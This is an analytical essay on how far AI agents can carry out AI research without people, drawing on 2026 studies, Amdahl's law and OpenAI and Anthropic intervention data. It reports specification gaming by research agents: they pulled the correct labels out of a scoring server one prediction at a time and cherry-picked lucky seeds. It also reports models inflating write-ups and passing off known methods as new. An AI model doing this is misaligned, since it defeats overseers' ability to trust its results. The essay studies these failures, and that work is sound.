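- *A random choice.* Over many repeats the average improvement is 1%, so a fifth of the result survives. The other four fifths came from choosing well.
- *Another AI.* Suppose a second model picks the best idea in three repeats out of four and the 1% idea in the other. The average improvement is 4%, so four fifths of the result survives.

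Together, these replacements distinguish an input that the run did not need from one that it needed but a machine could mostly have supplied. For some inputs, only one replacement is possible. A run cannot begin without a question, so the useful comparison for the task itself is with a question that an AI wrote.

Removing human contributions one at a time can miss some dependence on people. If a hint and a later human check would each have prevented the same mistake, removing either one alone does no harm, but removing both lets the mistake ruin the run. The test should therefore end with a trial that removes all the human contributions at once and lasts long enough for the effects to appear. If Cotra is right that unattended agents would take weeks to get stuck, a twenty-hour trial could show no loss.

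Anthropic has run a partial version of this test with another AI as the replacement. It took 129 moments from real research sessions in which a researcher had pursued a direction that turned out to be a detour. It showed Claude models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model's suggestion was better than the human's. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, won 51% of the time, and Claude Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

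But Anthropic had chosen moments where the researcher's decision left room for improvement. At 127 other moments, where the human's move was already strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. If 64% and 20% are rough win rates for the two groups, a model would suggest the better step at least half the time only if more than two thirds of all decisions resembled the first group. Anthropic also compared suggestions without carrying them out, so the figures do not show how much of the research would have survived.

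### Needed and optional involvement

A human contribution is *needed* if removing it would destroy a substantial part of the result, and *optional* if the research would go on much as before. Optional involvement may still be important for safety, but a company could drop it at any time without much effect on the research.

On August 7, 2026, for example, OpenAI confined its Astra model to more secure research environments because preliminary evidence suggested that it might have critical cyber capabilities. Over the next week, the number of GPUs allocated to Astra-class models in the reinforcement-learning work that OpenAI analysed fell by 59%. The allocation to other models rose by 17%, which offset about 85% of the drop. People had slowed one line of research considerably without contributing any ideas to it. If OpenAI lifted the restriction under pressure from a competitor, the Astra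 work could speed up again without any improvement in the model.

A log of decisions can help distinguish necessary human involvement from optional involvement. Suppose a person has to approve each of a run's 100 experiments and approves them all. Automatic approval would have produced the same run, as long as the agent would have proposed the same experiments without a reviewer. If the person had rejected ten as unpromising, the only way to know how much those rejections helped would be to repeat the run with the ten experiments allowed.

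Checks on research quality are the hardest to classify, because a check may change nothing in most runs and then stop a false result in the next. After reading inflated write-ups from GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5, Owen and Bye concluded that a person would need to check all of the AI's research carefully. Someone who saw only honest write-ups would probably have called human checking optional.

### Amdahl's law

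If some human work remains necessary, it limits how far automation can speed up research. Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, gives the limit. Let *p* be the share of the original working time that AI takes over, and *s* the factor by which AI speeds up that share. The speed-up of the whole is then

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose AI takes over 95 days of work in a 100-day project and people do the other 5. If AI works ten times as fast as people, its part takes 9.5 days and the whole project takes 14.5, a 6.9-fold speed-up. If AI works a hundred times as fast, the project takes just under 6 days, about a 17-fold speed-up. Even if the AI's part takes no time, the 5 human days remain, so the speed-up cannot exceed 20-fold.

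Anthropic has already encountered this kind of bottleneck. As Claude produced more code, human review began to hold up the work. Staff also had far more new ideas and tools than they could pursue.

A person can increase output by serving many runs, either by overlapping projects or by using the same work for several runs. In the example where AI works ten times as fast, a person with only one project spends most of the 14.5 days waiting. With three overlapping projects, the person is always busy and completes one every 5 days. That is 20 times the original output, the most that overlapping projects can achieve. Going further requires the same human work to count for several runs. If one five-day task specification serves ten runs, each run uses half a day of human time and the ceiling rises to 200 times the original output. However, ten runs on one question are seldom as valuable as ten separate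 projects. At OpenAI, a growing number of researchers run four or more agents at once, but the total of 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday suggests that in August 2026 one person was not yet serving very many runs.

Another reply is that people can concentrate on whatever AI cannot do. Eth and Davidson note that once AI automates 95% of tasks, researchers can put 20 times as much effort into the last 5%. That 20-fold gain is already Amdahl's ceiling, so concentrating effort does not raise it. The ceiling rises only if the human share shrinks, and a cut from 5% to 1% would raise it from 20 to 100. Anthropic describes setting the direction as a "single-digit fraction" of the work. If that means a share of working time, the ceiling could be from about 11 (for 9%) to 100 (for 1%), so a forecast depends heavily on a number that no one has measured well.

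A company can also skip the human step and accept more mistakes. Anthropic now has an automated Claude reviewer read every proposed change to its code. In a retrospective analysis, Anthropic estimated that this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai service. People had missed those bugs, so the estimate shows that Claude is useful as an additional reviewer, but it doesn't measure how many bugs would get through if Claude were the only one.

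These replies make Amdahl's law a weak argument against rapid acceleration, because the human share of the work is not fixed. Self-sustaining research has no human share by definition, so the law is not an argument against it. Other slow steps, such as training runs that take months, would then limit its speed.

### GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna

When OpenAI launched the GPT-5.6 family of models in July 2026, it announced that Sol, the largest, had post-trained Luna, the smallest. This came closer than most cases to AI developing AI. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*, a researcher gave Sol a "fairly under-specified prompt" through Codex, OpenAI's platform for coding agents. The prompt asked Sol to find the right training configurations, choose suitable GPUs, launch the training script and check that everything was running correctly.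 At the launch, OpenAI's Kathy Shi said that a team of senior researchers might previously have done this work and that an automated researcher now felt close.

Another OpenAI employee, Jason Liu, soon added that most of the configuration already existed, because OpenAI had used it to post-train Sol. Sol had to adapt it to the smaller model and run the job. Liu still considered this a huge deal, since it would otherwise have taken two staff researchers perhaps two extra weeks.

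In an exchange quoted by thezvi in *Better Call Sol The Workhorse*, Nikola Jurkovic asked whether the task had been even smaller. Jurkovic thought Sol had taken a configuration, made small changes to a file that schedules runs, and started a run in a controlled environment, separately from the post-training of the Luna that OpenAI released. OpenAI's Ted Sanders replied that Sol had not come close to rebuilding the company's infrastructure and data, but had done much more than press "play" on an existing system, completing a task that previously needed skilled employees. His reply left open whether the run was separate from the released Luna's post-training. thezvi judged the achievement impressive but overstated.

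People therefore supplied the decision to post-train Luna, the prompt, most of the training recipe, and much of the infrastructure and data. OpenAI published only a redacted version of the prompt. These accounts also leave open whether anyone intervened, how many attempts Sol made, and how the result compared with what the two researchers would have produced. The text of OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT‑5.6* (2026), does not mention the episode, and Kirgis and colleagues observe that the 81-page system card does not either.

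The existing recipe was probably the most valuable human contribution. PostTrainBench Lite, a test in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), gives a rough idea of how models perform without one. An agent gets five hours and one GPU to improve a small open-source model, and has to choose the training data and method itself. A score of 0% means no improvement, and 100% means matching a reference version that the model's developers had already tuned. Sol scored 50.3%, up from 38.8% for GPT-5.5. OpenAI concluded that its models often fell back on a narrow set of strategies and could not yet reliably design and carry out full post-training recipes. The small models and short time limit make this test an imperfect substitute for repeating the Luna run without the recipe, but the scores suggest that much of that run's result depended on the recipe.

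Sol did even worse when it had to invent a method, scoring the 15% that Owen and Bye measured. GPT-6 Astra, a later model, scored higher on the same task, but its training data probably included the paper it was meant to rediscover.

The Luna episode is good evidence of partial automation that saves skilled people weeks of work. It was also an unassisted run if nobody stepped in. The episode provides little evidence of self-sustaining research, because people chose the project and Sol's work ended with that job. It also does not show self-acceleration. Luna is a smaller and cheaper model than Sol, so training it did not give OpenAI a better AI researcher for the next cycle. This is consistent with the system card, in which OpenAI found that no GPT-5.6 model reached its High threshold for self-improvement and METR judged that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research.

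## Tasks, metrics and starting ideas written by people

The prompt that set GPT-5.6 Sol to work on Luna was loosely worded, but OpenAI's staff already had a working training recipe, which settled most of the important decisions. The length of a task specification is therefore a poor guide to how much people contributed. The decisions they left to the agent are a more useful guide.

| People settle in advance | The agent still has to decide | How someone can judge the result |
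|---|---|---|
| A metric, baselines and test data | How to raise the score | Automatically |
| The same, with a demand for a new method | Which unfamiliar method might raise the score | Automatically, plus a check that the method is new |
| A research question | What would count as an answer, and when the evidence is good enough | Expert review |
| A broad field | All of that, and which question to ask | Expert review, including whether the question was worth asking |
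| Nothing | All of that, and which field to work in | No agreed method |

Most recent experiments on automated AI research belong in the top row, as Kirgis and colleagues point out.

### Raising a given score

The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy built a simple example called autoresearch, in which an agent edits the training code of a small language model, trains the model, reads the score and tries again. According to *From Paper-to-Agent to AI Scientist* (2026), an online textbook, the system ran 700 experiments in two days and cut the time needed to train a model to the level of GPT-2, a 2019 model, by 11%. People had chosen the model, the score and the starting code, and the agent never had to consider whether training a GPT-2-class model faster was worth two days of computing.

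The starting code can matter as much as the metric. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* describes a test in which agents try to shorten the training of an image classifier that must reach 94% accuracy. The best known solution took 1.98 seconds. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could not improve on it, so the evaluators gave them an older solution that took 2.59 seconds. An agent that cut this to 2.1 seconds would reduce training time by 19% but still be slower than the best known solution, so readers need to know which code an agent started from to interpret a reported improvement.

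People can also get the specification wrong. Prime Intellect ran about 100 agent runs on a similar speed contest for language models, and its task file overestimated the noise, meaning how much the result varies between repeats of the same experiment. In 62 of the runs the agent measured the noise itself instead of trusting the file, and those runs cluster at the top of the results. In 42 runs the agent also discovered that the result shifts slightly even with the same random seed, because GPUs are not fully deterministic. Prime Intellect had deliberately left this out. That variation is much smaller than the variation between seeds, so an agent that knew about it could detect smaller differences between two recipes by comparing them on a shared seed. The checking may not have caused the better scores, since stronger models may simply be more likely both to check the noise and to find good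 recipes. But the agents clearly did some scientific thinking that nobody had written into the task.

### Weak-to-strong supervision

The study in which agents closed 97% of a performance gap, against 23% for two human researchers, is the best-known success on a task with a metric. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, describe how it worked. A small, weak model labels training examples, often wrongly, and a stronger model learns from those labels. The researcher's job is to find a training method that lets the strong model do better than its teacher. The score is the share of the performance gap recovered (PGR):

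PGR = (student − weak teacher) / (strong model trained on correct labels − weak teacher)

Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time and the strong model would reach 80% if it trained on correct labels. A student that reaches 75% has recovered 15 of the 20 points, a PGR of 0.75.

The main task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people preferred. The two human researchers, who were among the study's authors, spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for five days. Each had its own isolated computing environment, but they shared findings through a forum and exchanged code. They could submit predictions to a scoring server as often as they liked.

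The gap between the agents and the two researchers is smaller than it looks. If the researchers worked eight-hour days, they put in about 112 hours, a seventh of the agents' 800. They were also tuning known methods, while the agents could invent new ones and started with the researchers' code for the known ones. But each agent cost only about $22 an hour, so a company could easily afford seven times as many hours of agent work.

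Before the agents started, people had chosen the problem and two models with a wide gap between them, both small enough for a training run to finish within two hours. They had also built three datasets, checked that a model could not solve them from memory, and removed patterns that would give the answers away. In the coding data, for example, they balanced correct and incorrect solutions at every level of difficulty so that a model could not just guess "wrong" on hard problems.

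The agents still found shortcuts, none of which the researchers had predicted:

- On maths problems, an agent noticed that the most common answer was usually correct and ignored the weak teacher.
- On coding problems, agents worked out which model had written each solution and which models tended to be right. They also wrote tests and ran the solutions, which gave them the labels directly.
- Some agents trained with many random seeds, kept the luckiest result and built the next round on it.
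- Some extracted the correct labels from the scoring server. They changed one prediction at a time and watched whether the score rose.

Patching the environment led to new tricks. Capping submissions helped only when the cap was around ten in hundreds of hours of work. The researchers used the chat data for the main run partly because it was harder to cheat on than the maths and coding data. People had to keep repairing the metric and disqualifying entries that exploited it. Research that continued without people would need something else to do that work.

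The agents could use the scoring server without limit, so some of the 0.97 may reflect a good fit to that particular test, and results on other data are better evidence. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the study, the agents' best method scored 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on coding after some retuning. The coding score is still about double the human baseline. Their second-best method scored 0.75 on maths but made coding results worse.

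The researchers also tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. The method estimates how often the weak teacher errs on each type of example and corrects the labels accordingly. It produced a gain of half a point, too small to distinguish from noise. Anthropic describes it in its summary as the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues identify it as one that had scored 0.78. The researchers suspect they implemented it poorly, since they tried only one simple way of reading the large model's own preferences. The study provides no evidence that the agents' discoveries transfer, though one failed attempt is only weak evidence that they don't.

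### More benchmarks, better methods

A follow-up from August 2026, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, shows how much depends on the metric people choose. Chen, Wen and Kirchner asked agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 to train undesirable behaviour out of small open models. The ten behaviours included deception, compliance with jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into helping with something harmful) and sycophancy (giving up a correct answer because the user disagrees). Five agents worked on each behaviour for up to 48 hours, with about half an hour of training on one GPU per attempt.

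The researchers scored each attempt on three to five benchmarks. For each benchmark, they computed the fraction of the gap to a perfect score that the method closed. They then took the geometric mean of these fractions, which is zero if any benchmark fails to improve. They disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities, and kept one further benchmark hidden from the agents. For all ten behaviours, the top method on the agents' leaderboard beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark.

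The researchers then gave one team of agents a single benchmark for prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in the text a model reads. The agents closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. On two other prompt-injection benchmarks, their winning method closed 2.0% and −11.9%, so it made the model worse on one of them. A larger trial with jailbreaks had a similar result. Three teams each improved on their own benchmark, but their winning methods made almost no difference on average on tests the teams had not seen. In these trials, whether a method generalized depended heavily on which benchmarks people had chosen before the run started.

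Good metrics can also help agents make some progress towards useful work on large models. Claude Sonnet 5 worked for about 60 hours on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model, and raised that model's score on an automated behaviour audit to 65%. The released version, which went through Anthropic's full alignment training, scores 72%. The agent had optimized against this audit, which probably inflated its result, and it could only create training data, not change the training method. The result is still more encouraging than the failed transfer in April.

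### Vague directions and specific ideas

Both studies also tested whether agents benefit from human suggestions about where to start, and their results seem to conflict. In April, the researchers gave each of the nine agents a different, deliberately vague starting direction. They suggested that one agent use interpretability tools (methods for examining a model's internal workings) and that another consider reweighting the training data. A second team of nine agents without these directions did much worse. Its members soon converged on a few approaches, such as training the strong model on its own predictions.

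Anthropic reports that the team without directions reached almost triple the human score, which means at most 0.69. The removal test from the previous section gives a rough measure of what the directions contributed. Measured from the human score, the team without directions made at most (0.69 − 0.23) / (0.97 − 0.23), or 62%, of the gain made by the team with them. One vague suggestion per agent therefore accounted for more than a third of the improvement, although some of that could be luck because there was only one team in each condition.

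In August, Chen and colleagues supplied much more substantial suggestions. They recruited 28 researchers, each with at least a year of technical AI safety experience and a paper on at least one of the ten behaviours. The researchers proposed 30 training methods for seven of the behaviours, spending up to eight hours on each. The team launched 30 runs in which the agent started from one of these ideas and 30 in which it chose its own direction. Agents given a human idea had to implement it faithfully first, but could abandon it if something else clearly worked better. The two groups performed about equally well.

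One idea could cost $1,200 in researchers' time at $150 an hour, enough for 300 hours of agent time at the study's rate of $4 an hour. The agents' best methods also outscored the best human ideas on all seven behaviours. Chen and colleagues do not consider this a fair comparison, because the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing results and the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts.

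The two studies are compatible if the directions helped in April because they differed from one another, rather than because they were insightful. "Use interpretability tools" contains hardly any insight, but assigning different directions stops nine copies of the same model from all trying the same thing. In the main August comparison, every agent in a team started from the same human idea, so that idea could not have made their approaches more varied.

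A test by Chen and colleagues complicates this explanation. For jailbreaks, they compared seven teams with no human idea, seven in which all five agents shared one idea, and seven in which each agent had a different one. The teams with five different ideas started out more varied. On a scale where 0 means that every recent method belongs to one family and 3 means an even spread over eight families, they began at 1.9, against 1.5 for teams with a shared idea. But this advantage disappeared within about 20 attempts, and by the second half all three types of team were near 0.4. The teams with no human idea had slightly higher final scores, but the differences were too small to separate the three types.

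Varied starting ideas are therefore not enough to keep agents exploring different approaches. The directed agents stayed spread out in April but not in August, possibly because the problems differed. Weak-to-strong supervision, the April problem, is open and has no dominant solution, so a wide search can be useful. Methods for reducing sycophancy are well known, and 98% of the August agents' attempts on that behaviour followed one approach from a 2023 paper. If the standard approach is good, converging on it early does little harm. The August agents also ran on a newer model, which may have needed less help.

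The August runs also drew on human insight. Before any agent proposed a method, four other agents compiled a survey of published research, which the runs used whether or not they had a human starting idea. When Chen and colleagues removed the survey in a test on sycophancy, the share of the gap that the agents closed fell from 29.4% to 20.7%, though they ran each condition only once. They state that comparing runs with and without a human starting idea tests only whether an agent benefits from a person choosing its direction, not whether human ideas help. The agents could do without new advice from 28 experts partly because they could read the published work of hundreds of others.

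It also matters who wrote the suggestions. People supplied the vague directions in April. During development, Wen and colleagues tried a pool of ideas that Claude had written in advance, and the agents did much worse with it. Claude's ideas were also more specific than the researchers' directions, so the difference in results may not be due to who wrote them. Many of Claude's ideas clustered around the same approaches, and many that sounded good failed in practice after the agents had committed to them.

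Too much structure caused a similar problem. When the researchers imposed a fixed sequence of steps, from proposing ideas through planning and coding to full training, the agents did worse than with no prescribed workflow. An agent without one would often run a cheap experiment first, to check the assumption behind an idea, and pay for a full training run only if the assumption held. (This finding and the one about Claude's ideas come from development runs that the researchers did not repeat at full scale.)

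Nobody has yet compared the researchers' nine directions with nine vague and different directions written by a model. In the August study, Claude Opus 4.8 divided the published methods for each behaviour into families, and assigning one family to each agent would provide such a list. If agents did as well with that list, the April directions would count as a human contribution that a machine could easily replace. That seems the likelier outcome, given how little the directions contained.

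### When the method has to be new

An agent can raise a score by combining known techniques, and the weak-to-strong agents were allowed to do so. InnovationEval also has a metric, but it requires a new technique. The evaluators gave the agents a strong existing method as a baseline and asked for something better. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the gains of a published method called Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Claude Fable 5 achieved none of those gains.

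Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gains, but it slowed training considerably, and the figure was lower once Owen and Bye adjusted for that. Even the unadjusted improvement seems to have come from earlier methods that Sol already knew. Both models described their mechanisms in detail and presented them as new, barely acknowledging the existing work that their own reasoning had drawn on. An automatic score cannot show this, so someone had to read the submissions and compare them with the literature.

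Newer models made it possible to test agents that already knew the idea. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 had probably both seen the SDPO paper in training. Astra searched the starting code for the term "SDPO" and partly reimplemented the method, without mentioning where the idea came from. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but gave up after several negative experiments. Owen and Bye also gave the paper to Fable 5, which had not seen it. None of the models matched the original result.

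If the missing idea had been the only obstacle, supplying it should have closed the gap. Owen and Bye conclude that carrying out ideas, as well as having them, is still a bottleneck. Their evidence comes from a single method, and papers often omit details needed to make a method work, so a human team with only the text might also have struggled.

The 97% in the weak-to-strong study differs from the InnovationEval result partly because 100% means something different in each. In the weak-to-strong study, from April, 100% was the performance of a model with correct labels, and the human competitors were two people who tuned old methods for a week. In InnovationEval, it is the performance of a successful new method that a research team had thought worth publishing. Researchers seldom write papers about failed ideas, so the agents were competing with one of the better outcomes of human research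 rather than a typical week's work. Still, a laboratory that wanted to replace its researchers would need its agents to produce such outcomes at least occasionally.

### A question without a metric

When people supply only a question, the agent has to decide what evidence would answer it. Kirgis and colleagues call their two tests of this kind "shadow evaluations". One question was how the personas that language models adopt are structured and how well developers can control them. The other was how to detect when new data no longer resembles the data a tabular model was built to handle. The researchers who wrote the two unpublished papers also wrote the questions, and they gave no hints about promising approaches.

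Both reviewers thought that the agents' early hypotheses resembled their own first attempts, and were impressed by the literature reviews. The engineering was better than most of the team's collaborators had expected. The only error the agents could not get past was the scaffolding bug that people fixed. Before the runs, nine of the eleven collaborators who answered a question about this had predicted that the agent would get stuck in a loop of errors it could not resolve.

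The agents' problems began when they had to decide whether an idea deserved more work. The agent studying personas had planned 42 hours of exploration and three methods, but it tried only one, saw some encouraging results and settled on it after five hours. The other agent dropped each of its hypotheses after a failed experiment and committed to a negative result 40 hours earlier than planned. Its reviewer, Viet Nguyen, objected that the failure of a few signals could not show that no useful signal existed. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent, although they could see the balance and had been told to use it.

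The papers failed despite feedback. Each agent could send drafts to an AI reviewer that saw only the paper, and in fifteen rounds the reviewer never recommended acceptance. It raised many of the objections that the human experts later made, but the agents treated fatal objections much like minor ones. They also gave too much weight to a more lenient outside reviewing tool that had recommended accepting early drafts.

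Kirgis and colleagues group the problems into five recurring failures:

- poor judgement of what makes research publishable
- uncreative responses to flaws in the research design
- failure to back out of dead ends
- poor awareness of time and money
- drift away from explicit instructions

The last includes simple requirements such as length. Both papers ran to ten pages, one more than the conference allows, which would have been enough to reject them without review.

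The runs produced a few useful results. The personas paper scored 3 out of 4 for originality. Its most interesting finding was that training on only the *style* of bad answers did not make models broadly harmful, as training on a narrow set of such answers can.

Kirgis and colleagues also found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented results, whereas agents in the studies with a metric repeatedly tried to cheat. The agents without a metric started with attractive claims and withdrew them when the evidence didn't support them. The most likely reason is that they had no number to inflate, though some of the collaborators thought settling early for a negative result was itself a way of getting out of the task. A metric seems to both help an agent see when an idea is working and give it something to exploit.

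The metric may not explain the whole difference between these failures and the earlier successes, because the problems also differed and none of these studies gave agents the same problem both with and without a metric. In the failed runs, the evaluators also gave the agents the conference's reviewing criteria and a minimum time to spend exploring. Most importantly, the questions were good, since experienced researchers had spent months on each and had found enough to fill a conference submission. An agent that picked its own question would have no such assurance that it could find an answer.

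### A broad field, or nothing at all

A few projects let the agent choose the question within a field. In ResearchArena, the test environment in *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026), agents come up with ideas, plan and run experiments, and write papers. The study concludes that scores from an automated reviewer cannot be trusted on their own and that computing power was not the bottleneck. The AI Scientist-v2, the successor to The AI Scientist, submitted three papers to a workshop at a 2025 conference, and one scored above the acceptance threshold. The system's developers then withdrew that paper, as they had agreed in advance.

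Peer review is an unreliable test at this level. NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, has twice had two separate committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and repeating the process would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. Reviewers with a few hours per paper may also struggle to judge whether anyone needed the question answered, a judgment the agent now makes instead of people.

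In every experiment that Kirgis and colleagues list, people supplied some of the starting material, and even the most self-directed experiments have a fixed goal. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, coding agents rewrite their own code, but scores on programming benchmarks written by people determine which versions survive. A company would probably also give its agents at least a broad instruction, such as to build a better model. The realistic test is whether agents with such an instruction can keep finding specific problems worth solving after they have finished the obvious ones.

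### Human researchers work on assigned problems too

It may seem unfair to count a human-written task against an agent's autonomy, because doctoral students take questions from their supervisors and engineers at AI companies take targets from their managers, yet their work still counts as their own. Kirgis and colleagues also point out that many forecasts of rapid AI progress assume this arrangement, in which researchers delegate whole projects to agents and judge the results.

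The argument is correct for some purposes. Writing the task should count for little in deciding whether the agent or the person who wrote it deserves credit for a method. Someone who wants to know whether a laboratory could do more with the same staff can largely ignore who set the problem.

The argument fails for self-sustaining research because it compares an agent with a single researcher instead of a whole laboratory. Students can rely on assigned problems because their supervisors produce them. If a laboratory replaced every student with an agent, it would still need the supervisors. Students also learn to find their own research problems, and some become supervisors, which is how a research field continues after its founders retire.

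Agents also tend to receive much more finished problems than students do. A supervisor seldom gives a student a question with a reliable score, working baselines and data already cleared of misleading patterns. A student who found that the score was easy to fool would have to report it, since finding such flaws is part of the job. Several of the weak-to-strong agents exploited the flaws instead. The shadow evaluations are closer to what a student faces, and the agents did poorly on them.

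A more promising defence is that people could write a few good tasks and let agents work on them for years. Chen and colleagues used the same basic set-up for ten behaviours, so the human work per run was already falling. Kirgis and colleagues admit they do not know how much of frontier AI development is open-ended and how much consists of improving well-specified scores. If it is mostly improving scores, agents might need very little new direction from people.

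But Chen and colleagues note that people have to revise benchmarks as models get better. The more successful the agents are, the sooner someone has to do this. Chen and colleagues accepted a benchmark only if the untrained model scored between 0.05 and 0.9 on it, because a model near the top has little room to improve. They also inspected about 25 examples and 25 model responses by hand before accepting each one. They warn that a new or rare kind of failure may have no benchmark, which leaves the agents with nothing to work towards.

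A run on a human-written task can therefore show that an agent can search for methods, run experiments and, if people supplied only a question, judge its own evidence. Even a good result cannot show that the agent would have found the next task. Testing that would mean having agents write task specifications, giving these and human-written ones to the same research agents, and checking which led to results that held up on new data and larger models. Wen and colleagues expect the main bottleneck in alignment research to move from having ideas to designing evaluations, which is the skill this experiment would test.

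## Steering and hints during a run

Once a run has started, people can still take back decisions that the task specification left to the agent. They can reject a plan, point out a mistake or supply the missing idea. Zimmer and colleagues treat this as normal even at the highest of their five levels of AI involvement, where an agent runs its own experiments for hours or days. The researcher still reads the agent's report from time to time, adjusts priorities and refines the plan. Zimmer and colleagues warn that an agent may otherwise pursue an unproductive direction for too long.

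### What an intervention supplies

Interventions differ in how much of the research they contain. This table grades them from least to most, with examples from an imaginary version of the optimizer run:

| What the person supplies | Example | What the agent no longer has to do |
|---|---|---|
| A repair to machines or access | Restarting a crashed server | Keep its equipment working |
| Permission to continue | Approving the next batch of experiments | Nothing, if the person always agrees |
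| Clarification of the task | "The memory limit applies only to training" | Interpret an ambiguous instruction |
| A judgement that something is wrong | "That improvement looks too large" | Notice the error |
| A direction to try | "Look at the momentum" | Decide where to search |
| Part of the answer | "Normalize the momentum before orthogonalizing it" | Find the idea |

A person who tells the AI that something is wrong, or suggests a direction to try, is usually steering the run. Both kinds of input also contain a little research content. Real examples can fall between two grades, such as the hints OpenAI gave its model during First Proof, a set of unpublished math problems.

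Clarifying a task during a run is a late form of task specification. It does little harm to the evidence if the person would have said the same thing before the run, but it is more suspicious once results have come in. For example, if an agent's method works only on short texts, a researcher who has seen this can rescue the result by "clarifying" that the task was about short texts all along.

It also matters who noticed the problem. *AutoResearchClaw* describes SmartPause, a feature that estimates the system's uncertainty at each stage and calls the researcher when it is too high. The threshold adapts, so the system pauses more often at stages where the researcher has frequently overruled it. A person who spots the trouble unprompted contributes more than one who gives the same hint after the system pauses at the right moment, because in the second case the system has done part of the work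 itself.

An intervention can get a low grade even if the run depended on it. When people fixed the scaffolding bug in the shadow evaluations, for example, the repair contained no research, but the run needed it. The grade shows how much of the research came from a person, so the removal test is still necessary to find out whether the run needed the help.

### Why counting interventions misleads

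Suppose that in another version of the optimizer run, people restart servers fifty times, and in a third, a researcher types one sentence telling the agent to normalize the momentum. That hint supplies about three of the five percentage points of improvement. The run with the hint is much weaker evidence that an agent can do research, even though people intervened only once.

Measuring human time instead of counting messages solves part of the problem. METR's pilot experiment *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned participants to work with either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Everyone had eight hours of active human time to make the same fine-tuning script run faster. People working with Fable 5 matched the eight-hour result of the Opus 4.6 group after about 4.4 hours, a 1.8-fold speed-up. This is a useful measure of how much human work a better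 model saves, but it can't show whether people spent those 4.4 hours on decisive ideas, which may take ten seconds to type, or on waiting for the script and reading its output.

Even feedback with almost no content can greatly raise an agent's success rate. Suppose an agent working alone produces a correct proof 20% of the time and cannot tell which of its proofs are correct. If a mathematician reads each attempt and says only "wrong, try again" until a correct one arrives, for up to ten independent attempts, the success rate rises to 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. Most of those successes depend on the mathematician's verdicts, even though the mathematician contributed no mathematics to the proofs.

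### Interventions at OpenAI

OpenAI has published data on how often its own researchers step in. It used an AI agent to classify the tasks that people in its research organisation gave to coding agents from January to July 2026, and to judge whether those tasks succeeded. OpenAI excluded tasks whose outcome remained uncertain and grouped the rest by the estimated time a person would have needed. Success rates generally rose, but over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour group involved at least one intervention.

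OpenAI takes this as a sign that agents still need significant human steering, especially on complex tasks. The figure is only suggestive because it does not break interventions down by what people supplied. A task where someone only renewed a password could fall into the same half as one where someone supplied a brilliant idea. The exclusions may also matter, because it is easier to establish whether code works than whether an experiment was worth running. The data therefore probably underrepresent the tasks that most require research judgement.

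In November, OpenAI published an update with a more direct measure, the share of delegated tasks that agents completed with no intervention. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), this share rose from 13% in March to 35% in October for tasks of four to eight human hours, and from 23% to 46% for tasks of two to four hours. OpenAI changed its method for this comparison, so these numbers do not continue the earlier series. It also warned that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate. If they learned which tasks agents do well and delegated more of those, the share would rise even if the agents stayed the same.

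How often agents succeeded without intervention varied widely with the kind of work. From August to mid-October, they did so on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but on only 25% of tasks that involved writing code to run and serve models.

Interviews with OpenAI's researchers give some idea of what people still contributed. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that the researchers criticized the agents' judgement about what research is worthwhile. They credited people with the ideas they discussed from GPT-6 Astra, but said that Codex had helped produce key insights for the pretraining of the later GPT-6.2 Astra. Agents at OpenAI have apparently begun to supply parts of the answer, the most valuable kind of contribution in the table.

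Anthropic uses a similar-sounding measure that allows much more human involvement. It estimates that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. According to The Rundown AI, leading means completing most of a task from a broad prompt *under human supervision*. A task could therefore count as led by Claude even if a researcher supplied a decisive hint. The estimate also relies partly on ratings that Claude produced.

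### Ten tasks in a row

Self-sustaining research requires many tasks to succeed one after another. OpenAI's first figure gives a rough ceiling on how often that could happen without help. If over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved an intervention, then fewer than half of all such tasks succeeded unaided, even in the best case where every task succeeded. If the tasks are independent, the chance of ten unaided successes in a row is at most

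(1/2)¹⁰ = 1/1,024

or about once in 1,000 tries. The newer figure of 35% gives about one in 36,000. At the 79% that agents achieved on monitoring, the chance would be almost one in ten, and at the 25% for inference and serving code it would be about one in a million.

These numbers may be far too pessimistic, because some interventions were surely unnecessary. A researcher watching an agent may step in to save twenty minutes even though the agent would have recovered by itself, and the task then no longer counts as an unaided success.

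An agent can also try again after a failure. If each attempt independently has a 35% chance of success, an agent with three attempts per task would complete 73% of tasks and get through ten in a row about 4% of the time. With ten attempts per task, it would get through all ten tasks 87% of the time. These figures hold only if the agent can recognize a failed attempt, which the mathematician did for it in the earlier example, and if the attempts really are independent. An agent that has misunderstood a problem may well misunderstand it on every attempt.

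The tasks are also not independent. A project consisting mostly of work that agents do well would go much better than the average suggests. But an unnoticed error in an early task can spoil everything built on it. Researchers also chose these tasks partly because they expected agents to manage them, whereas a system working alone would have to attempt whatever came next.

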